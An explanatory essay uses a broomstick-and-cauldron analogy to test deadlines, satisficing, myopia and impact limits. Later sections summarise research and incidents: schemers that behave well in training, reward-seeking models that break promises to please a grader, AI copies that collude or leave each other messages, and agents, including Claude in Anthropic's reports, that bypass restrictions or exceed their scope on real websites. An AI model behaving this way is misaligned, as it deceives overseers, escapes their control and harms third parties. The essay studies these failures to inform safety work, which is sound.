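The argument relies on *Cromwell's rule*, which holds that a reasoner should never be completely certain of a matter of fact. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. A reasoner updates its odds by multiplying them by the strength of the new evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. A broomstick that was certain the cauldron was full would therefore stay certain even if the cauldron leaked.

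Arbital concludes that there can be an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each taking more effort than the last, with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

Suppose the cauldron looks full, and the broomstick thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it isn't. Each further check, with another bucket if needed, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.0009 points, the second 0.00009, and the tenth about a trillionth of a point. All possible checks together are worth only 0.001 points, but the broomstick has no reason to stop if the objective doesn't penalise effort. A time penalty of 0.001 points per check would stop it before the first one.

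Some philosophers think arguments of this kind move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that agents have several goals. He has uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues too that an agent may seek some power without seeking enough to cause a catastrophe.

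These are good replies to the claim that almost any intelligent agent will try to take over the world, but they are weaker here because the broomstick has only one goal. Its designers narrowed its objective for safety, which also removed the competing goals that would give it a reason to stop.

The only remaining deterrent is the risk to the cauldron itself. Seizing a power station to run more checks is not worthwhile if it removes 0.0009 of doubt but adds 0.01 to the chance that angry villagers smash the cauldron. An ordinary agent would therefore recheck the water level and do little else. Endless checking becomes catastrophic only when an agent is so powerful that seizing resources adds less risk to the cauldron than the doubt those resources would remove.

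### A quart of milk

A fixed time frame removes most of the incentive for open-ended effort. If the goal is for the cauldron to be full at 1pm, checking it after 1pm can't affect whether the broomstick succeeded. The broomstick may still use every second before then, but it has no reason to start anything that would help only later. *Superintelligence 12* likewise suggests that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working directly on the task.

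The wording of the time limit matters. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that it would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery. He offers this as an example of a goal that doesn't favour gathering resources, not as a way to make AI safe.

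Critics answer that his point holds only until the milk arrives. Afterwards, the agent might think there is one chance in a million that it delivered the wrong carton. If it did, delivering the right one next year would still be better than never delivering it, so the agent has a reason to keep checking. An agent told to deliver the milk within ten minutes has no reason to keep checking after that, because a late delivery is worth nothing.

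The same critics think a repeating goal could also be safe. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it seized the planet to recount this year's paperclips, people might resist and ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that risk would be larger than the chance of a remaining counting error. This may well stop the checking, but unlike a goal with a single deadline, a goal that repeats forever gives the AI a reason to guard against being switched off, because it would then miss its target in every later year.

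### Settling for good enough

People usually *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Designers can build satisficing into an agent's objective or into how it chooses, and Arbital explains why only the second stops the agent from putting in endless effort.

The cauldron score is already a satisficing objective, but an agent that maximises its expected score still tries to bring the probability of success closer to 1. Under a satisficing decision rule, such as the 0.95 threshold, a plan that scores 0.9999 is no more acceptable than one that scores 0.95, so the agent has no reason to keep improving a plan that meets the threshold.

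The rule doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans the agent will choose. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the threshold and 300 of them flood the workshop. An agent that picks at random causes a flood 30 per cent of the time. An agent that starts its search with the most forceful plans may cause one every time. Even the plan that a maximiser would choose is acceptable, because its expected score is above 0.95.

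A satisficer could also accept a plan to build a maximiser and let it fill the cauldron. For the same reason, if a satisficer can rewrite its own program, its objective doesn't rule out becoming a maximiser. Arbital adds that every part of the agent would need a similar limit. For example, a satisficing broomstick might contain a routine that improves its use of memory "as far as possible", which is an open-ended goal.

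Designers could add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as taking the one that uses the least energy. This rules out converting the planet into computers, but it favours opening a sluice gate over carrying buckets, even if opening the gate has larger effects. If the rule is instead to take the plan with the least impact, designers again have to choose a baseline and a list of variables.

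### When the clock may be wrong

A deadline stops the checking only if the agent knows that it has passed. Suppose the broomstick's clock shows 1:01pm, but the broomstick thinks there is one chance in a million that the clock is fast and the true time is 12:59. Let p be the chance that 1pm has not yet passed, and let g be what another action would add to the score in that case. If 1pm has passed, the action adds nothing, so its expected gain is

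p × g + (1 − p) × 0 = p × g.

This is above zero however small p becomes. Since p multiplies the gain from every option equally, it does not change their ranking, and the broomstick chooses as though it were sure that time remained. By the evening, time could remain only if every clock in the village were wrong or someone had deceived the broomstick, so it would choose actions suited to those possibilities. Critics imagine that it might even try to invent a time machine, on the slight chance of returning to noon.

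Dalrymple's shutdown timer counters this incentive by penalising the agent for staying on too long. In the earlier example, staying on gains the agent at most 600 points if time remains and loses it 60,000 if the next step falls after the deadline. The agent therefore does better to switch off once it puts the chance of missing the deadline above about 1 per cent. But Cromwell's rule also means that the agent can't be sure it will really be off, so it has a slight reason to leave something behind that can finish shutting it down.

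The problem arises only for an agent that forms beliefs about what time it is. Many reinforcement learners receive the step number as an input, and their programs end after the last step, so they have no reason to check whether the number is right. An agent that works in the world for days and reads the time from other machines is more likely to consider whether that time is right, though it would have to be unusually persistent to act on a one-in-a-million chance that it isn't.

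### Helpers without a deadline

In *Fantasia*, the apprentice's attempt to destroy the broomstick produces more broomsticks carrying water. A broomstick with a 1pm deadline could have a good reason to build helpers, because they would finish the job sooner. It would have no reason to give them a deadline, and would leave one out if adding it took ten seconds that it could spend filling the cauldron. A helper with an open-ended goal would have all the reasons to seek power that the deadline removed for the first broomstick.

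Some scoring rules make this worse by giving credit for results that are still to come. Suppose the broomstick pays 0.001 points for each second until it stops. It can carry the water itself in 300 seconds, or spend five seconds starting a faster helper that needs another 150. Each method has a 95 per cent chance of success:

| Plan | Score if the expected result counts | Score if only a cauldron already full counts |
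|---|---|---|
| Carry the water | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Start a helper and stop at once | 0.945 | −0.005 |
| Start a helper and wait for it to finish | 0.795 | 0.795 |

Under the first rule, the broomstick does best to build a helper as its successor and switch itself off. One proposed remedy is to reward only past achievements, as in the last column. The broomstick then gains nothing from work the helper does after the broomstick switches off. This weakens the motive for leaving a successor in charge of the future, but the broomstick still builds the helper and still has no reason to stop it afterwards.

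A stronger remedy is to extend the shutdown requirement to every agent that the first one creates. The broomstick could then lose 60,000 points by creating a helper without a stopping rule, so it would have more reason to choose a simple helper that reliably stops than a powerful one that might not. Designers would have to define what counts as a successor. An AI can also influence the future through things that are not agents, such as the altered physics data that leads scientists into a dangerous experiment.

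An AI would need extraordinary ability to build a successor from scratch in ten minutes, but starting a copy of existing software takes seconds, and AI agents can already create sub-agents.

### Help now in exchange for help later

An agent with a deadline places no value on anything that happens afterwards, so it would trade away its influence over the future for a very small gain before the deadline. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. Someone offers it stamps today if it can guarantee them payment tomorrow. The AI cares only about today's stamps, but to get them it has to arrange tomorrow's payment.

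Dalrymple accepts a similar objection that John Wentworth raised to Dalrymple's laundry robot. The robot could start a long-lived AI that gathers resources, and offer those resources to anyone who helps it fold laundry in the next ten minutes. Agents with overlapping deadlines could also trade with one another, so that the group pursues power over many years even though no member looks more than ten minutes ahead.

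Buyers have some reason to be wary, because the broomstick gains nothing by keeping a promise after 1pm. It can therefore sell only what it hands over or sets in motion before then. This rules out years of loyal service, but not a key, a password or a program that makes automatic payments.

This route therefore depends more on someone being willing to give the AI what it wants in return for its help than on the AI being extremely capable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs that seek things such as reward or deployment can often be satisfied with very few resources, so other misaligned AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over.

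Designers could try to satisfy the agent first. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which works for its trainer only as long as that seems the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less helpful. A broomstick that already expects to score 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 from a bribe. A maximiser would still take the bribe, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would not need it.

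Even without an outside buyer, designers can create an incentive for an AI to act for the future. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that adds features to a program and is scored by a person who estimates how many users each feature will attract. The AI receives its whole reward within the episode, but the best way to earn it may be to predict which features will attract the most users and add those. An agent whose task is to imitate a person can also make long-term plans, because people make them.

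### A button that costs the next episode ten points

Under some theories of rational choice, a myopic agent could act for the future even without being paid. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button. Pressing it earns the agent 1 point in the current episode but takes 10 points from the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should apparently press it every time. Its score depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did:

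| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | −9 |
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |

Pressing earns one more point whatever the predecessor did. But the predecessor was running the same program in the same situation, so it very probably made the same choice. An agent that takes this into account compares only two scores, −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain, so it refrains. This kind of reasoning about others who think alike is called *superrationality*.

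The two choices don't have to match perfectly. If the predecessor chose the same way with probability q, the expected score is 1 − 10q for pressing and −10(1 − q) for refraining, so refraining is better when q is above 55 per cent.

The agent treats its choice as evidence about what its predecessor did, even though the choice doesn't change the past. As a result, it gives up a point, which benefits its successor. Myopia was supposed to prevent this kind of sacrifice. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the button as a model of deception, in which an AI gives something up by behaving well in training so that a later version can pursue its real goal.

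An agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. In another version of the game, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that is certain it is at step 5 presses. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so it does not press. Pressing has a positive expected value only if the agent puts that chance below 10 per cent.

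Uncertainty can make selfish players cooperate in a similar way. Suppose two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and lose 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. A coin toss then decides whether to swap their moves. If only one player defects, both now average half a point, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise take account of both.

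In a stranger case, an agent suspects it is part of a simulation. It can press one button to gain 1 point and end the game, or another to lose 1 point and give its predecessor 10. The agent might think that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and press the second button to improve its chances of existing.

### An agent with a deliberately simple decision theory

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes to prevent such reasoning with what it calls "dumb decision theory". This is so far a list of requirements, not a finished theory. The agent should:

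- always defect against copies of itself;
- cheat on deals that rest only on similar reasoning;
- never wonder which agent, or which moment, it might be;
- never pay for the benefit of someone who may be simulating it;
- never turn itself into, or build, an agent that breaks these rules.

Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements. In the basic game it presses the button, because pressing can't change what the predecessor did. But it fails the last requirement. In many games of this kind, causal agents score worse than agents that cooperate with their copies, so a causal agent may have a reason to rewrite itself.

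Readers of the proposal object that the third requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. An agent could be completely certain of its place and still believe that it is in a simulation. Designers would have to make it believe specifically that ordinary people built it on an ordinary planet, and they may not be able to shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. BoMAI might avoid some of the uncertainty because it plans with only the world-model it considers most likely, but this doesn't help if that model describes a simulation.

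*Non-myopia stories* gives a simpler reason for doubting that agents will cooperate across episodes. Training that rewards only the current episode discourages an agent from sacrificing reward to benefit later ones. This pressure ends when training does, and it fails where helping later episodes somehow raises the current reward. Cooperation across episodes therefore depends on similar copies of the agent, an agent that reasons about them, and training that has left this reasoning in place.

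Myopia alone does not make an agent safe, even if the agent never cooperates across episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective. Designers could list each step a power-seeking agent would take and give 1 point for each step that matches the list. An agent that cared only about the current step would then follow the whole plan.

### Whether baselines and causal limits do better

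An impact penalty discourages most forms of endless checking, because the penalty for turning the planet into computers would far outweigh the gain in task score. But the agent also can't be certain that its impact is small. If it can lower the expected penalty a little by making people's reactions more predictable, it has a reason to keep doing so. A limit on causal paths usually doesn't penalise effort, although BoMAI's fixed number of steps caps how much it can do.

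Doubts about the clock mainly affect deadlines, while successors cause problems for other limits too. If the baseline is inaction from the latest step, it includes any helper that is already running. The agent then isn't penalised for what the helper does later, unless simulations predicted those actions when the agent started it. A baseline from before the helper started counts all of its actions, but may include a backup AI that would have done the same damage, which would then go unpenalised. A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for changing a user's tastes, but also no reason to stop a helper from changing them.

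Trade is less of a problem for an impact penalty based on the state of the world, since the penalty counts whatever the agent expects a buyer to do with the key. But trade can defeat a path-specific objective by opening a causal path that the designers didn't include in their diagram. Suppose a recommender gains nothing from changing its users' tastes. A political group could offer to send it thousands of extra visitors if it showed more outrage articles, and the clicks from those visitors would count in full.

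Superrational reasoning poses a different problem for causal limits. It can link an agent's choice to its predecessor's even though no causal path leads from the later choice back to the earlier one, so removing arrows from a causal diagram doesn't remove the link. The same reasoning could weaken an impact penalty that treats each AI as though the others were off. Two AIs that expect each other to think alike might each supply half of a harmful plan if the joint result improved both their task scores, and neither AI's penalty would count that result.

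## Do trained AI systems stay within the limits they are given?

The agents in these arguments pursue exactly the objective their designers gave them. Trained systems may not, because developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They reward some of its outputs, adjust the model to make such outputs more likely, and hope that it learns the goal they intended. Even if developers found the perfect deadline, they would still have to train the system to adopt it as part of its goal.

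### Short episodes and short-range goals

The obvious way to train an AI to respect a deadline is to use short episodes. If each of the broomstick's episodes lasts ten minutes, nothing that happens afterward affects its reward for that episode, so one might expect the trained broomstick to pursue only outcomes within each episode.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main argument for this expectation and discusses that argument's limits. Training does not directly push a model to care about anything after the episode, and it works against models that give up reward now for something later.

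But training discourages a long-range goal only if pursuing the goal lowers the reward. Suppose one broomstick wants a full cauldron at the end of each episode, while another wants cauldrons to be full for the next century. If both spend the whole ten-minute episode carrying water, they earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither goal. The broomstick with the century-long goal might carry water because a high score keeps training from changing that goal. Carlsmith calls a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later a *schemer*.

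Even when episodes last a month, training still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after they end. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because a model that has practised thinking a month ahead already has many of the habits it would need to plan further. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition.

Developers may also try to create long-range goals on purpose. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to give each reward, so it may reward actions that a judge expects to be profitable, much as MONA relies on an overseer's approval. The model might learn to pursue next year's profit, or only the judge's approval. If it does learn a long-range goal, it may learn the wrong one. A judge who can't tell whether today's plan will cause harm in three years will score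 a model that aims to avoid that harm the same as one that doesn't.

### Harm that comes after the conversation

Developers also use ordinary safety training to make models consider effects beyond the episode. Carlsmith points out that when developers train a model to be harmless, they may reward it based on single conversations, but they want it to avoid causing harm long afterward too. The model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and it shouldn't complete a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century from now.

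A model that placed no value on anything after the conversation might still refuse to help build a bomb, because training had rewarded refusals. But in a situation unlike any in its training, it would have no reason of its own to avoid later harm. Developers therefore can't just aim for goals with the shortest possible time horizon. They want a model that pursues nothing beyond the episode but still avoids causing harm after it ends, which is closer to a terminal condition than to a deadline.

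Carlsmith suggests that AIs could be useful without long-range goals. As with MONA, an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still help people reach a distant goal, if they can recognise a good next step. He grants that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-range, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-range system into a long-range planner.

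### A game against one's past self

An early experiment showed that a learner can act for the future even when its reward formula ignores the future completely. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had agents play a repeated game much like the button that costs the next episode ten points. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

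| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step. But an agent that keeps defecting gets −0.5 at each step, while one that keeps cooperating gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward counted. An agent that ignored the future would defect, so they counted defection as passing the test.

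Simple learners passed the test, but many failed once the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of high-scoring ones. A learner that has been cooperating scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so the training tends to copy the cooperators. It therefore favoured learners that behaved as though they looked ahead, even though none of them did.

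Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeats its last action, it mostly experiences cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. The superrational agent in the button game makes the same comparison, but by reasoning about its copies rather than from a skewed sample of experience.

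Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, a remedy that moves the learners between copies of the game at every step so that a different learner gets the benefit of cooperating. This brought cooperation close to the level of the simple learners in most versions of the game. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

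These were tiny systems, so the results don't indicate how often a language model would learn to act across episodes. But they mean that designers can't rely on the horizon in the reward formula alone and also have to look at the rest of the training process, including how they decide which versions of a system to keep.

### AIs that want to score well

Much of the misbehaviour that developers now catch looks like an attempt to score well. A model may write the expected answers into its code so that it passes the tests, or play down problems in its own work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of goals that could produce such behaviour. A *fitness-seeker* wants whatever training selects for, or something close to it, for its own sake. The post distinguishes three main types:

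- a *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode;
- a *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reward that will reinforce its current action;
- a *deployment influence seeker* wants to go on shaping what the deployed AI does, even if that costs it reward now.

An AI that cares only about its current episode or action resembles the myopic agents of the earlier arguments, although nobody gave it a deadline. Redwood Research considers such AIs safer than schemers in several ways. Developers can often easily give them what they want. Different copies don't share a goal, so if developers use one copy to monitor another, the monitor gains by reporting misbehaviour. They may also reveal themselves. If developers honestly offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated container, a reward-seeker that believes the offer would set its reward to the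 maximum, even if that meant never being deployed.

How far ahead a reward-seeker looks depends on what it treats as an episode, which Redwood Research defines as a set of actions that share a reward. An AI rewarded after building one small training environment has little time to seize power first, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have months. Short, separately rewarded tasks therefore also help limit this risk, though they make coordination somewhat harder.

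Short-range goals are also easy to exploit. In the earlier example, a broomstick sells a key to a buyer who helps with its cauldron before the deadline. Redwood Research considers a stranger case, in which an AI responds to rewards that arrive much later. Rewarding an AI takes so few resources that whoever ended up in power could reward every AI that had helped. A single ambitious copy of an AI could therefore recruit the other copies by promising to reward them once it had taken over.

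A fitness-seeker's goals might also change while people are using it. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and a single copy that adopts an ambitious goal could spread it to others. A copy might adopt such a goal because a user gave it an enormous task, or because it hid a mistake and then had to hide the cover-up. If the copies share memory files or a codebase, the ambitious copy can leave messages that draw others in. It has a strong incentive to do so, and copies that care only about their current reward have little reason to resist. Testing a model before release would not reveal a goal that it acquires later.

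Developers could make the problem worse by training against all the misbehavior they notice, because this may remove the AIs that grab reward openly and leave those that wait until nobody can catch them.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes to reduce these risks by paying the AI as long as developers don't catch it behaving dangerously. Suppose the AI values the payment as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best reward it could get, and is 95 per cent sure that developers will pay. Seizing control is then worthwhile only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. A very powerful AI might be that confident, and payment would not satisfy any ambitious goals it also had.

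Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative. The analysis also depends on whether models act on their expectations about what will be rewarded, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Following the user or the grader

It is hard to measure whether a model is seeking a high score or trying to help, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards helpful answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

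The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Each set of beliefs about one party takes about 4,600 documents. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

gap = (how often the first copy uses style f) − (how often the second copy uses style f),

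where f is the style that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe what both the grader and the users prefer. A model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them because it assumed that users like them too. The researchers also keep the preferences out of the prompt, because a model that saw them there might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

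The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

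Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| The copy believes the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
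|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. The gaps between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because reading so many documents about honesty seems to have made the early version more honest regardless of what it believed about the grader.

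Two checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and in most tests the method identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of these, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, up from 33 without that training. For another, the training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

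The o3 versions were unfinished and had no safety training, so these rates don't describe a product that people used. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Within those limits, the study gives developers a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere, because a model trained to stay within an agreed scope may do so only where it predicts that a grader will reward it.

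The study doesn't establish how far into the future such a model's goals extend. Its definition of reward-seeking covers a model that seeks approval for its own sake, which might have no goals beyond the end of the episode, and one that seeks approval to protect some distant goal, which might be a schemer. Both would show a large gap.

### A rule given many turns earlier

An agent can also break a limit without any motive to do so. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but never delete an email without permission. The agent obeys at first, but when the user asks it to continue after a long, unrelated conversation, it starts deleting emails without asking.

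Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested for this failure in 103 scenarios. Each had four versions, with a short or long history and with the rule either repeated in the final request or left in the history. Nobody in the scenarios tried to trick the agent. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed the task but broke the rule:

| | Rule repeated | Rule only in the history |
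|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history alone did not stop the model from following the rule, but it failed when the rule lay far back and nobody repeated it. Shen and colleagues also use a stricter count, which includes a failure only if the model safely completed the matching version with the repeated rule. By that count, GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1), four other large models in 6.8 to 9.1 per cent, and a small one, Qwen3.5-4B, in 27.8 per cent.

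Even a modest failure rate matters for an agent that works for months, because the risk builds up, as it did for the planner that kept submitting plans. If an agent had an 11.5 per cent chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in ten opportunities would be about 70 per cent. This forecast is probably too pessimistic, because the measured rate is an average. If the failures come from a few difficult scenarios, a user whose tasks are unlike those scenarios may never see a failure.

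In their tests, Shen and colleagues reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5.5 by adding two safeguards. One stores each rule when the user gives it and repeats it when a related task comes up. The other checks every proposed action against the stored rules and can block it. Neither safeguard changes the model's goals, so their success fits the view that the model had lost track of the rule.

### Side effects on a computer

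Benchmarks have also begun to test for side effects that no rule mentions. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The researchers added checks for side effects to some of the tasks. In one case, an agent asked to upload a project also published a secret key that the project contained. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and ran out of storage.

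The researchers also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. The agents went around the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14 per cent. One repeatedly force-closed a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. These figures are not rates of harm, because such shortcuts don't always do damage. But when the agents got stuck, they often kept trying when a careful assistant would have asked for help.

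Other benchmarks test for harms that are hard to notice. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is innocent and the harm becomes apparent only while the agent is working. *SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards, such as allergies and clashing medicines, that an agent can detect only by combining two harmless facts, which may be on different screens. An agent that misses the connection can cause harm despite good intentions, and a tighter scope would not help, because the harmful action is the one the user asked for.

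Testers, like designers, struggle to list everything an AI must not do. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a scoring guide written in advance can't cover every way a task might go wrong, such as an agent adding an extra item to a shopping basket. It therefore uses a separate review of the whole run to look for actions that nobody requested. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searches for failures by repeatedly rewording harmless tasks in response to what the agent does, and it found severe unintended behaviour in several leading agents. Because the method selects for failures, it shows that they can happen in realistic tasks but not how common they are.

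### Actions on real websites

Some agents have exceeded their limits outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and everyday work. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

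In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

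Anthropic investigated a separate group of cybersecurity incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which the company calls recklessness. These problems call for different remedies, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may think a limit doesn't apply, while a reckless model may know that it does.

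Recklessness resembles the broomstick that floods the workshop to fill the cauldron. But as far as anyone knows, no deployed system has a bounded-effect objective, so these incidents are not failures of one. While working on a task, Claude exceeded limits that were stated in words or built into its tools. Nobody had trained it to disregard outcomes after a deadline or subtracted a penalty for its impact from its reward. The closest experiments, on preferences between runs of the same length, used small models and hypothetical choices.

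The incidents are therefore evidence against relying on a stated scope alone, but they provide little evidence about whether a bounded objective would work. A deadline might not have prevented them, since an agent that has to finish by 1pm can still get around a paywall at 12:50. An impact penalty might have prevented them if its list of variables had included access to other people's data.

Anthropic has responded mainly by restricting what its models can do. It has cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the sealed room around BoMAI, these measures can contain an agent whatever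 its goals, but only while it operates inside them.
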